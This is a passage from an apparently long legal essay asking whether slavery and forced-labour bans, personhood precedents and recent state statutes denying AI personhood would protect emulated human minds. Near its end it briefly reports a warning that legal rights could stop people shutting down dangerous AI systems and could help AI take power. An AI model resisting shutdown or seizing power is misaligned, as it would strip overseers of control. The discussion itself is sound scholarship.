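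That last point is the best argument for protecting only human beings, because a species rule covers the infants and coma patients whom a test of capacity would leave out. The New York majority feared that once judges start weighing scientific evidence about who deserves liberty, they might extend it beyond elephants. But a court can treat being human as sufficient for protection without treating it as necessary. Protecting emulations would not reduce anyone else's protection, though judges would have to decide how accurate an emulation must be, which would bring back some of the testing that the species rule was meant to avoid.

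Michigan's Court of Appeals put more weight on duties when it rejected a petition on behalf of chimpanzees in October 2025. Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the judges considered it central to personhood that people give up some natural liberty and agree to obey the community's laws, which chimpanzees can't do. A copy can make this exchange and remembers having lived by it. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), with Justice Elizabeth Welch dissenting.

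A case on whether elephants can be legal persons is still pending in Hawaii. In January 2026, a state appeals court ruled in a six-page order that Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, are not "persons" (*Hawaii court of appeals elephants are not persons*, 2026). The state's Supreme Court agreed to take the case and heard argument in November (Ladao, *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, 2026). A win for the elephants would give emulated persons their first American precedent for a right to liberty outside our species, while a loss would add little to the rulings they already face.

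New York's precedents leave the role of biology unsettled. The Happy majority cited *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corporation* (1972), in which the same court refused to treat foetuses as legal persons, to support the proposition that courts should not extend personhood beyond living humans. Yet according to a passage that Liebman quotes from *Byrn*, legal personality is not a question of "biological or 'natural' correspondence". The court has therefore denied personhood both to a foetus, despite its human biology, and to an elephant, despite its mind. Neither case involved a being like the copy of the accountant, which has a human mind without human biology.

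### "Individual" and "every human being"

Some laws use words that are harder for a copy to satisfy than "person". American statutes often say "individual", which the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) ordinarily means a human being. The family of Azzam Rahim, an American citizen who died in the custody of Palestinian intelligence officers, had sued the Palestinian Authority under a statute that makes "an individual" liable for torture. The Court ruled that they could not sue an organisation under that statute. Congress can give the word a wider meaning, but it must give some indication that it is doing so.

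A federal appeals court applied this to software in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor on two patent applications. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court, following *Mohamad*, held that DABUS could not be one. It said it did not need to consider what rights an AI system might have.

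*Thaler* comes closest to a ruling against an emulation, because it concerned a program and rested only on the meaning of "individual". The Fair Labor Standards Act also protects an "individual", so the firm would cite *Thaler* in any suit over wages. The copies would reply that both courts were separating human beings from something obviously different, a government body in one case and an invention machine in the other, and that neither case had a claimant who could describe her own childhood. They could add that in 2002 Congress defined "person", "human being" and "individual" in federal statutes to include every infant of our species who is born alive, but did not say that the words include nobody else. Still, a presumption in favour of the ordinary meaning is hard to overcome, and a trial judge would probably leave any broader reading to a higher court or to Congress.

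The American Convention on Human Rights (1969) is the one text in international law that addresses the point directly. Article 1(2) defines "person" as "every human being", and Article 6 bans slavery and involuntary servitude. The Convention binds most Latin American states but not the United States. In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied on the definition when it advised that companies generally hold no rights under the Convention.

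To win under this treaty, an emulated person in Mexico or Brazil would therefore have to prove that it is a human being, not just a person. The argument that the copy *is* the accountant would then matter a great deal, because the accountant was a human being on any reading. If that argument failed, the copy would have to persuade the court that "every" human being includes one without a human body. The drafters wrote "every" so that governments could not leave out groups of people. They were not thinking about what people are made of, so their choice of word leaves room for the copy's argument but doesn't support it.

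### Statutes that deny personhood

Until recently, people who thought the law protected only humans had to infer this from old texts. Several American states have now passed statutes containing versions of the rule, mostly in response to campaigns for animals and rivers and to the spread of AI.

| State | What the law does | Would it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | Probably, as AI or as an object |
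| North Dakota, 2023 | Defines "person" for the purpose of reading the state's statutes | Depends on how a court reads the definition |
| Utah, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, nonhuman animals and the environment, among others | Probably, as AI or as an object |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Defines "person" in the state's code to exclude AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines | Yes, as software |

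Commentators disagree over whether North Dakota's law bans recognising new kinds of person. The original bill did, and would even have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies. Liebman traces how legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition before passing the bill. The definition guides judges interpreting North Dakota statutes, but does not forbid anyone to recognise a new kind of person in another way.

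Idaho's law states that the listed things "shall not be granted personhood", but the copies would argue that they are already persons and don't need to be granted it. They might also deny that they are *artificial* intelligence, since an emulation reproduces a natural one. Utah's law addresses the first argument by also forbidding government bodies to "recognize" personhood. The second argument is weak in both states, because a program that does not count as AI may still be an inanimate object.

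Tennessee's law leaves much less room for argument, since it names "a software program". A copy would have to argue that it is a mind that a program produces, not the program itself. Philosophers might take that argument seriously, but a Tennessee judge reading a plain definition probably wouldn't.

Summaries of the Tennessee law conflict because the bill changed shortly before it passed. The version in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) also defined a "human being" and a "natural person" as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and "life" as a condition that separates animals from inorganic matter. LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate replaced these definitions on 6 April 2026 with a single exclusion from the meaning of "person". The enacted law's official caption, given in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, mentions only "person". The law firm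 Orrick's online tracker still lists four terms, apparently following the earlier version. The final vote was 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House.

The original bill would have required a court to find that a copy was not a living member of the species, even if the court accepted it as human in every mental respect. The enacted law gives "human being" and "natural person" no special definition, so a copy could at least argue that it is covered by a Tennessee statute that uses either term. The firm would reply that a natural person is a kind of person, and that the legislature has already said software is not a person.

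None of the sponsors seems to have had emulations in mind. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) justified the bill by citing companies that had appointed AI systems as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office. But judges generally apply the plain words of a statute even to cases its drafters never imagined, and an emulation is software.

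Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, similarly proposed to deny AI systems personhood, but also to declare them all nonsentient. This rule would go further than Tennessee's because it would settle a question of fact by legislation. Even if neuroscientists testified in court that a copy feels distress, the law would still treat it as nonsentient.

### What a state definition can and cannot do

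No state can narrow the Thirteenth Amendment by redefining a word, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. If the amendment protects emulations, it protects them equally in every state. State courts would also have to hear their claims. In *Haywood v. Drown* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state may not bar federal civil rights suits from its courts because it disapproves of them.

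But state law provides most of an ordinary worker's day-to-day protection. If the firm locked the living accountant in her office, the police could arrest her manager for kidnapping, she could sue for false imprisonment, and a friend could ask a state judge for habeas corpus, which in states such as Colorado works against private captors as well as officials. She could also claim her unpaid salary under the state's wage laws. Under Tennessee's definition, a copy could not use any of these remedies that depend on a statute protecting a "person". The definition does not affect rules that judges have developed, such as the basic law of false imprisonment. Utah's ban affects those rules too, because it applies to the courts.

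The most serious loss for copies may be access to a guardian. A copy cannot call a lawyer while it is paused, and one that the firm resets every morning would forget any plan to call one. State courts appoint guardians for children and for adults who can't protect their own interests, but a Utah judge could hardly appoint one for a copy without recognising it as a person.

The gap could also keep the copy out of federal court, where an individual's capacity to sue normally depends on the law of the state where that individual lives. A federal judge could get around this by appointing someone to sue on the copy's behalf, and would have good reason to, since a state could otherwise defeat a constitutional right through a procedural rule. But somebody would still have to find out about the copy and bring the case, and fewer people would be in a position to notice with state courts and agencies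 closed to it.

### Whether the line is worth keeping

The law professor Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, gives reasons for keeping the bans limited to human beings, at least for AI. He accepts that the history of slavery makes a powerful analogy, but warns that equating machines with oppressed humans "risks trivializing the moral achievement of human rights". He also objects that the analogy leaves out the difference between feeling something and simulating it. People readily attribute minds to things that talk, as users of the chatbot Eliza did in the 1960s even after being told how it worked. Like Chesterman, the New York majority objected to comparisons with slavery, and called the dissenters' comparison between Happy and enslaved people "odious".

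The warning has real force against today's chatbots but much less against an emulated person, since that term assumes what Chesterman says is missing. The copies also do not need to compare themselves to enslaved Americans, because the natural comparison is with the accountant, who could quit her job. The warning still raises a problem of proof. Until somebody can show that an emulation has a mind, granting it the protections that enslaved people fought for might mean protecting only a very good recording.

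Chesterman also worries that people would use artificial persons to escape blame. If the law treated a driverless car as a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. A firm that owned emulations might similarly blame one of them for falsifying the firm's accounts.

The risk that firms would shift their liabilities onto software is a good reason to prevent them from doing so, but it doesn't justify letting them own the software. The law could free the copies from ownership and still hold the firm liable for their work, just as employers already pay for harm that their employees cause on the job. Employment solves the problem better than ownership does, because a firm that hires a human accountant remains liable for the accountant's work even if the accountant has no savings.

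Chesterman's conclusion is more cautious than the statutes. He writes that most legal systems could give AI some kind of legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. This leaves open whether to protect a future program, while Utah forbids every court in the state to consider it. One can hold that no existing program deserves protection without supporting such a ban.

Supporters of the statutes answer that elected representatives should make a decision this large. On the campaign site Elect Michele, *Machines are tools people are persons* argues that without the Tennessee bill, which Representative Michele Reneau sponsored in the House, courts will decide whether AI qualifies as a person. The judges in New York and Colorado agreed that legislatures were the right place for such arguments. There is also a practical reason to leave decisions about emulations to legislatures.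 A court can order a firm to release a particular copy, but it can't easily design rules for how many copies anyone may make, who pays for the computers they run on, or whether each copy should get a vote.

Liebman distrusts this deference because of how legislators have handled the subject. Representative Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, summed up his bill by saying it identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it", although the law leaves corporate personhood intact. Liebman finds that the sponsors relied on apocryphal examples and misdescribed what animal and environmental campaigners wanted. He urges judges to keep deciding questions about personhood that fall under the common law, the body of rules developed by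 courts.

Liebman writes as an advocate for animals, and poor debates in two states do not show that legislatures can't do better. But his criticism is stronger for emulations than for the subjects he discusses. Legislators in Idaho and Utah did debate animals and AI, though badly. Nobody seems to have debated emulated humans before passing laws that would probably deny them personhood, at a time when no one could say what an emulation would be like or how to test one. A legislature can repeal such a law, but repeal would require the votes of people who might by then depend on cheap emulated labour, and the emulations could not vote.

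American states ended slavery through both legislation and the courts. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, which freed children born after it, but only once they had worked for their mother's owner until the age of 28. In Massachusetts, judges and juries undermined slavery within a few years by applying a line in the new state constitution that "all men are born free and equal". The Massachusetts precedent helps emulated persons more, because judges there took general words at face value even against people who held legal title. But the claimants were undoubtedly human, and their opponents could not cite a statute that said otherwise.

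## The view that recognition as persons would not be enough

Suppose a court rules that each of the accountant's 1,000 copies is a natural person, so the firm cannot own them. A worker freed in 1865 could at least walk away from the plantation. Copy 412 could not leave in the same way, because it runs on computers that the firm rents and would stop running if the firm stopped paying for them. The firm would also still have the stored file, from which it could start a new copy that does not know about the judgment.

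On a third view, recognition as persons would leave problems like these unsolved, because legislators wrote existing protections for beings with one body, one lifespan and a character that nobody else can edit. The arguments for this view come mostly from philosophers who are proposing new rules and say little about the slavery conventions. The claim that the old bans would fail is therefore partly an inference from the gaps they want to fill.

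### Rights that do not carry over

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They argue that some questions need attention before then, including how to treat digital people, who would include emulated persons. They write that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what protection could look like. They see a case for rights against interference, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue. But they think that very many human rights make no sense for digital beings, which would also need some protections that humans don't.

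If an emulated worker resigns in the afternoon, the firm can load a copy it saved that morning, which hasn't resigned. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a right to permanently leave certain conditions, backed by a ban on reloading copies that have objected to it.

That ban would need careful drafting. The morning's file was saved before the copy objected, so a rule covering only copies that objected would let the firm start again from that file. If legislators extended the rule to every earlier file, one copy's refusal would stop the firm from starting any others, including some that might have been glad to exist. The slavery bans offer no guidance on this because they protect persons, and a file that experiences nothing may not be one.

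It is also unclear what would count as killing a copy. The philosopher Anders Sandberg surveyed such problems in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Interviewed for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he described "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the last save. If a firm caused a partial death every evening by resetting a copy, a prosecutor might charge the manager with a killing for each reset, or with repeatedly causing amnesia, or might decide that no existing offence fits.

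Sandberg also asked whether a contract binds both copies when one party to it is copied, what happens to a marriage when one spouse is copied, and whether an inactive backup is entitled to a share of the original's property. He asked whether every copy is guilty of what the original did before the scan. If the accountant once falsified a client's books, all 1,000 copies remember doing it, and a court might have to choose between punishing 1,000 people for one crime and punishing no one.

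Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tentatively offer a partial answer in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They point out that the law already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two copies may be more alike than a person and their younger self. Related copies might therefore share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over a reputation or intellectual property.

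Votes are harder to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if each running copy had a vote, whoever copied themselves fastest would hold most political power. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of minds. None of the slavery bans requires a state to let anyone vote, so the bans would not have failed if copies could not vote. But a judge who believed that freeing the copies would also give them the vote might hesitate to free them.

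The speed at which an emulation runs could also matter. A Gizmodo report on a talk by Sandberg raised the question of "time-rate rights", or whether an emulation is entitled to run in real time so that it can deal with the rest of society. A firm that ran copy 412 at a thousandth of normal speed would not have paused or deleted it, but a 30-day deadline for an appeal would expire after about 43 minutes of the copy's own time.

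### Copying, consent and ownership

Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not be put to work without it. They add that consent is not a reliable safeguard. A designer could engineer it, or employers' demand for compliant workers could lead one unusually compliant individual to copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass." The bans on forced labour apply only when a worker is unwilling, and these workers might all be willing.

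They also argue that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But equal status would not always mean identical rules. Because digital minds are easy to copy, the law might restrict their reproduction in ways it doesn't restrict human parents. It might also limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive for making them. This would be hard on the copies, who would lose their votes because of their maker's crime.

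Copyright law treats the owner as the victim of piracy, but Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They point out that copies of a mind may also depend on their shared skills for a living, so a single theft could ruin all of them.

They suggest that the law might limit an individual AI's freedom to sell the valuable intellectual property it contains, so that developers still have a reason to invest in training. For emulations, such a limit could stop copy 412 from selling its file to a rival firm and undercutting the other 999. It could also in effect restore the firm's ownership, if the firm rather than the copies held the right to refuse a sale.

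In a passage that Chomanski (2022) quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability*, Sandberg warns that anyone with access to an emulation's computer could erase, change or secretly copy the emulation. He recommends strict privacy protection and "legal protection or ownership of the hardware" for the emulated person, since the hardware is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help.

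Owning the hardware they run on would be awkward for the accountant's copies, because they might share a data centre with hundreds of other customers and the host might move them between machines several times a day. Legal protection like that given to tenants seems more workable. It could forbid the host to switch off a copy until the copy had somewhere else to run, though somebody would have to pay for the electricity in the meantime.

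A thought experiment by the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski shows how little legal status might change. A genie lets a frozen embryo grow into a child, but implants an indestructible device in its body. The device lets a man called Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill it at the press of a button. The child would be a legal person from birth, and a court could convict Balthasar of murder if he killed it. But the child would still depend on his restraint for its whole life.

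Chomanski concludes that whether anyone may create such a being depends largely on how other people are likely to use their power over it. He considers licensing and inspection, but doubts that officials would be more trustworthy than the people they supervised. He prefers competition. Emulations could pay rival security firms to protect them, or choose their citizenship, so governments would treat them well to collect their taxes. Both ideas depend on emulations already earning money and being able to leave, and copy 412 could do neither until somebody else freed it.

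### Rules about which minds anyone may make

The slavery bans govern how people treat persons who already exist, but do not limit what kinds of person anyone may create. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the law may need to set such limits, and propose minimum standards for the design of sentient digital minds. Under these standards, a mind should be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and signal that it wants to leave its current circumstances.

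An accurate emulation of the accountant would already have the mental abilities for all this, because she had them. For emulations, the standards would mainly limit which abilities an owner could edit out and how the owner could connect a copy to the outside world. The connection matters because a copy that can output only a column of figures cannot tell anyone that it wants to stop.

As protection for workers, though, the standards are weaker than the law that already covered the accountant. An American employee can usually resign for any reason, but a worker who can say that they want to leave may still not be allowed to. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest a right to leave, and they call the design standards minimal. But a legislature could easily enact the standards without that right.

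The standards have one advantage over the slavery bans, under which a court must find that the claimant is a person before it can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that design rules should not wait for agreement on which systems are conscious, because people are unlikely to agree. An inspector could check that a program has a working way to refuse, without deciding whether the program is conscious. For this to work, legislators would have to drop the word "sentient" from the proposed standards.

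MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest banning attempts to simulate living people without their consent. This would stop a firm from secretly running a copy of a living accountant. But a ban that protected only the living would not apply if the scan had killed her. Requiring consent before the scan would close that gap, though consent can mean very little. Marinotti and Lubin recount in JURIST that the main character of *Upload* accepts the company's terms of service while dying on a hospital gurney.

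Legislators would also have to decide what "simulate" covers. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues discuss AI models that imitate a real person's psychology, values and way of communicating. A broad ban would cover such models, including a chatbot trained on somebody's letters, while a ban limited to emulations would give a firm one more reason to insist that its product was only an imitation.

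Bostrom and Shulman go further and would regulate the creation of digital minds to prevent any that would not have adequately good lives. They would also give society the power to monitor even privately owned computers, with something like a child protection service for the minds inside. To protect legitimate secrets, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether a crime is taking place and then deletes its memories of the visit. Copy 412 might object to this safeguard, because one of its own complaints is that its memory is wiped after every shift.

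*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online critique, finds parts of that paper's list too anthropomorphic, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds it was never meant for. That may be fair for AI systems with alien motives, but the objection is weaker for emulations, which would start out with human wants and fears.

### The case for relying on the old bans

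Courts have often applied old bans on slavery and forced labour to new methods of exploiting workers. An Alabama law presumed that a worker who took an advance on his wages and then quit had committed fraud. The US Supreme Court struck it down under the Thirteenth Amendment in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), even though nobody claimed to own the worker. In *Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 4 of the European Convention to human trafficking, which the article doesn't mention. Lawyers for the copies could argue that resetting and reloading are also new methods of doing what the bans already forbid.

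Asking for new laws could also weaken that argument. If campaigners tell a legislature that emulations have no protection, the firm's lawyers will quote them in court. A defeated bill would be worse, because the firm could cite it as proof that the legislature had considered and rejected protecting emulations. The Colorado justices who ruled against the elephants already reasoned that their legislature would have been explicit if it had wanted so large a change.

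Legislators might also pass laws that do the opposite of what campaigners want. Bostrom and Shulman expected no significant regulation until AI came close to being a humanlike personal assistant, and thought it was too early to call for any. AI has since reached that point, and Utah and Tennessee have responded by denying it personhood. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* describes similar resistance in the press in early 2026, including a warning from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that legal rights might stop people from shutting down dangerous systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse share some of this concern. They do not want digital people to have as many rights as possible, because some rights could make it easier for AI to take power, and they think the most important work for now is research.

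Still, new law does not have to undermine old law. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the federal crime of involuntary servitude covered physical and legal coercion but not purely psychological pressure. Congress responded in 2000 by creating a broader offence of forced labour while keeping the old offence. A bill on emulations could likewise state that it leaves existing protections intact. Such a clause would not help if the bill were defeated, so when the bill is introduced matters more than how it is drafted.

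Marinotti and Lubin warn against turning to human rights law by reflex when a technology changes this much. They note that the activists in *Upload* campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded, although the people who need help are those already uploaded.

The third view seems overstated for the clearest abuse. Once a court accepts that the copies are persons, making them work unpaid under threat of deletion looks like forced labour under the existing definition, so no new statute is needed. The view is much stronger when applied to the stored file, because a firm could release every copy that asked to leave and start a replacement from it each time. The firm could then obey every court order and still have all the accountants it needed.

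### Where the three views part

People who think the bans protect only human beings need to answer only the first question below, because on their view the answer excludes every emulation. The other two views differ mainly on the remaining six questions.

- Who can enter the protected class? The answer might be anyone with the right kind of mind, or only living members of our species.
- What counts as ownership? Lawyers could dispute whether copying, pausing and deleting a program are powers of ownership under the 1926 definition.
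- What counts as unwilling? An owner might edit a copy until it agreed to work, or keep only the copies that did.
- What counts as employment? Wage law measures work in hours, which a fast computer can stretch.
- What counts as trade? Sending a file to a buyer abroad could be trafficking in a person or an ordinary sale of data.
- Who must enforce the bans? Most of them bind governments, while the copies would be running on private computers that no official may ever have examined.
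- What is exempt? Several of the bans make exceptions for prison labour, military service or emergencies, and a government might want to use copies for all of these.

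## How slavery bans came to cover people once left out

People who think the bans already cover emulated persons can point out that courts and legislatures have several times extended protection to people whom a law's drafters had overlooked or meant to exclude. Courts and legislatures have also refused to do so, and some of those refusals lasted decades. How much this record helps the accountant's copies depends on who was left out, who extended the protection, and why.

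### Somerset's case

Charles Steuart bought James Somerset in Virginia and took him to England in 1769. Somerset escaped two years later, but Steuart had him captured and chained aboard a ship on the Thames, bound for Jamaica, to be sold there. Allies of the abolitionist Granville Sharp then asked Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice of the Court of King's Bench, for a writ of habeas corpus. According to the law report, *Somerset v. Stewart*, the ship's captain answered that he was holding Somerset on Steuart's orders.

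Mansfield freed Somerset on 22 June 1772 in a judgment of about 200 words. In its best-known line, quoted in House Divided's *1772 Somerset Case*, he called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law". Positive law here means a statute or a clear, long-standing custom. Steuart could point to neither in England, so the captain had to let Somerset go.

Mansfield said in 1785 that Somerset's case had settled only that a master could not carry a slave out of England by force, though much of the public had concluded that slaves became free when they reached the country. Van Cleve (2006), in *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective*, argues that Mansfield decided far less than the public believed, and that Black servants in England remained in "near slavery", in which their masters kept most of their control over them but could not punish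 them without limit. Mansfield had estimated that freeing them all would cost their owners £700,000, and before ruling he had suggested that Steuart end the case by freeing Somerset voluntarily. The slaveowners had meanwhile asked Parliament for a law in their favour and failed to get one. Parliament did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833, when it voted £20 million in compensation for the owners but none for the people they had enslaved.

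The rule that survives from the case is that whoever claims to own a person must justify the claim. Van Cleve credits Mansfield with a new idea in English law, that anyone who came to England had some minimum legal protection regardless of race, birth or free status, unless positive law took it away. By that reasoning, copy 412 would not need to find a law that freed it, because the firm would have to find one that let it own a person.

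The firm would cite copyright and ordinary property law. The copies could reply that those laws authorise people to own programs in general, and that Mansfield required clear authority for anything as odious as slavery. A statute like Tennessee's, which excludes software from the meaning of "person", comes closer to such authority, although it doesn't expressly authorise anyone to own a mind. But Mansfield's rule would help the copies only if a court first accepted that they were persons, whereas nobody in 1772 denied that Somerset was one.

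### New forms of bondage

In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), Justice Miller wrote that the Thirteenth Amendment, which had abolished plantation slavery, also "forbids any other kind of slavery, now or hereafter." One of his examples was Mexican peonage, in which labourers worked for a creditor to pay off a debt, often without ever clearing it. The other was the "coolie" trade, which shipped Chinese labourers abroad under long contracts that many could not escape. If either developed into slavery on American soil, he wrote, the amendment would make it void.

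Miller also explained why the amendment mentions "servitude". After Britain abolished slavery, planters in the West Indies had kept freed people at work under long apprenticeships, and a ban on "slavery" alone might have allowed Americans to do the same. Maryland had tried it, and Chief Justice Salmon Chase had used the amendment to free an apprentice there.

Congress had already banned peonage throughout the country when Miller wrote. The Peonage Act of 1867 was aimed mainly at New Mexico, where the practice predated American rule. It voided any law or custom that held people to labour for a debt, even if they had entered the arrangement voluntarily. So Congress made this extension, and the Court later approved of it in a passage that did not affect the butchers' case before it.

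The words "now or hereafter" are about as useful to an emulated person as any in the Supreme Court's opinions. A business that wipes its workers' memories every night could well be a new kind of slavery. But Miller's examples were new systems of labour and new nationalities of labourer, so the passage gives much stronger support for applying the amendment to methods that nobody had thought of in 1865 than for applying it to a new kind of being.

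The same is true of the main international extension. In the Supplementary Convention of 1956, states undertook to abolish four practices whether or not they met the 1926 definition of slavery:

- **Debt bondage**, in which people pledge their labour against a debt, but the creditor does not count the work's reasonable value towards repayment or sets no limit on how long it lasts.
- **Serfdom**, in which tenants must live and work on another person's land and cannot change their status.
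- **Servile marriage**, in which a family gives a woman in marriage for payment without a right to refuse, a husband or his family transfers her to someone else, or another person inherits her when he dies.
- **The handing over of children** by parents or guardians so that somebody can exploit them.

Some of these definitions fit emulated work surprisingly well. Suppose the firm declared its copies free but billed each one more for computing time than the copy could earn. If the copies are persons, that would be debt bondage. A copy that can run only on its host's machines is in a position much like a serf's, though a court would have to decide whether a server counts as land.

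Diplomats rather than judges made this extension, and they made it cautiously. States promised to end the four practices "progressively and as soon as possible", so a government that moved slowly could still say it was complying. As in this treaty, states have usually dealt with a gap in the ban by naming the practice they had missed, without redefining the word "person".

### Two petitions for freedom

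The Circuit Court for the District of Nebraska did consider that word in *United States ex rel. Standing Bear v. Crook* (1879). The Ponca people had moved from Dakota to Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma. Standing Bear, one of their chiefs, testified that 158 of the 581 who went had died within a year or so. He left with a small group of followers, carrying his son's bones for burial at home. The army arrested him and 25 others on the Omaha reservation, and General George Crook held them there to send them back.

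The government's lawyer argued that only citizens could ask a federal court for habeas corpus. Judge Elmer Dundy replied that Congress had written "persons" and "parties" in the statute, not "citizens". He looked up the ordinary meaning of "person" in Webster's dictionary, which gave, among other senses, "a self-conscious being; a moral agent; especially a living human being". He found this broad enough to include "even an Indian". He added that a Native American who broke the law would be tried like anyone else, so it would be unjust to deny him a court in which to challenge his own imprisonment. The government also pointed out that no Native American had ever obtained the writ from a federal court. Dundy called this a non sequitur, since courts do not lose a power by leaving it unused.

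Emulated persons could use nearly all of this reasoning. If they are persons at all, they are self-conscious beings and moral agents, and the word "especially" in the definition introduces the usual case without excluding others. They would also be the first of their kind to bring such a claim. But Dundy concluded that Congress had meant to protect "all mankind", and a judge could fairly quote that phrase against them.

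Dundy then looked for a statute or treaty that allowed the army to send the Poncas back. He found none, so he ordered their release, much as Mansfield had released Somerset. The government appealed, but Justice Miller, the author of the *Slaughter-House* opinion, refused to hear the case because the Poncas had already gone. No higher court reviewed the ruling, and it did not make Standing Bear a citizen. In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a man born into a tribe did not become a citizen by leaving it, and Congress did not extend citizenship to all Native Americans until 1924.

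Seven years after Standing Bear's case, a man held as a slave by another Native Alaskan asked the District Court for Alaska to free him (*In re Sah Quah*, 1886). He had been captured and sold as a boy, and had since lost an eye and had his ears mutilated. His owner answered that both men were Tlingit, that holding slaves was a custom of their people, and that American courts had no authority over it. The owner's lawyer also argued that the Thirteenth Amendment did not apply to Native Alaskans.

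Judge Lafayette Dawson called the amendment's language "sweeping and far reaching" and freed the man. The case is in some respects a good precedent for emulated persons, because the owner was a private individual, no state law supported him, and the judge looked at how the petitioner lived rather than at what local custom called him.

But Dawson freed the man by holding that the Tlingit had no right to make their own laws. Elsewhere the United States had made treaties with tribes and largely left them to govern themselves, and in 1883 the Supreme Court had held that a federal court could not try a Sioux man for killing another Sioux. Dawson reasoned that because no treaty existed with the peoples of Alaska, they were "dependent subjects", like wards under a guardian. A court could similarly end the firm's ownership of emulations but put the copies under a guardian who decided where they ran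 and what work they did.

### When being a person was not enough

Roman lawyers called slaves persons, even though slaves could be sold. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, explain that the jurist Gaius used *persona* for every human being and then divided persons into free and enslaved. A narrower use of the word also developed, which excluded slaves because it covered only those who could own property, owe debts or go to court.

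The slaves who ran businesses for their masters used a fund called a *peculium*. Chesterman notes that some scholars have proposed this arrangement as a model for AI, since the slave could do more than an agent could without being a legal person. The accountant's firm would probably welcome such a law, because Copy 412 could then manage a budget and make deals with clients while the firm still owned it.

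In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens, so Scott had no right to sue in federal court. He had sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live in Illinois and the Wisconsin Territory, where slavery was illegal. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for the majority, relied on what he believed the Constitution's framers had thought of Black people, and refused to let later changes of opinion affect the answer. He also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, because the Fifth Amendment says that no "person" may be deprived of property without due process, and he read this as protecting slaveholders.

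Taney was wrong about the history as well as the conclusion. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in dissent that free Black men had been able to vote in five states when the Constitution was ratified, so they had been among the people who adopted it. The copies have a weaker historical argument than Scott had. Their lawyers can criticise a judge for limiting a word to what its drafters expected, but they can't show that anyone treated emulations as persons in 1865, because none existed.

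The Thirteenth Amendment freed enslaved people but left *Dred Scott* in place. As the Supreme Court recalled in 1873, the people it freed were still not citizens and could not become citizens without another amendment. Southern states meanwhile passed laws that kept them out of some towns except as menial servants, stopped them from buying the land they farmed, and barred them from testifying against white people. The Fourteenth Amendment overturned *Dred Scott* in 1868.

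The forced labour convention of 1930 plainly covered colonial workers, but it gave governments a transitional period in which they could still compel people to work on public projects. They could compel only able-bodied men who appeared to be between 18 and 45, for up to 60 days a year. The Slavery Convention of 1926 had allowed a broader exception, since a state could exclude its colonies when it joined.

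France ratified the 1930 convention in 1937 but kept forced labour in its African colonies until 1946, when the French assembly passed a bill from Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a deputy recently elected in Ivory Coast. The International Labour Organization's members did not agree to delete the convention's transitional rules until 2014. A government that depended on emulated labour could likewise accept that emulations are persons but announce that freeing them would take time. Emulations might have no representative like Houphouët-Boigny in the legislature to push for their freedom.

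### The Persons Case

The best-known ruling on the word "persons" was about seats in the Canadian Senate, not slavery. Canada's constitution of 1867 allowed the Governor General to appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate, and successive governments took this to mean men. Five women from Alberta, led by the magistrate Emily Murphy, asked for a ruling, and in 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada decided against them. The judges accepted that "persons" usually includes women, but reasoned that women could not hold public office under the common law of 1867, and that Parliament in London would have said so explicitly if it had meant to change that.

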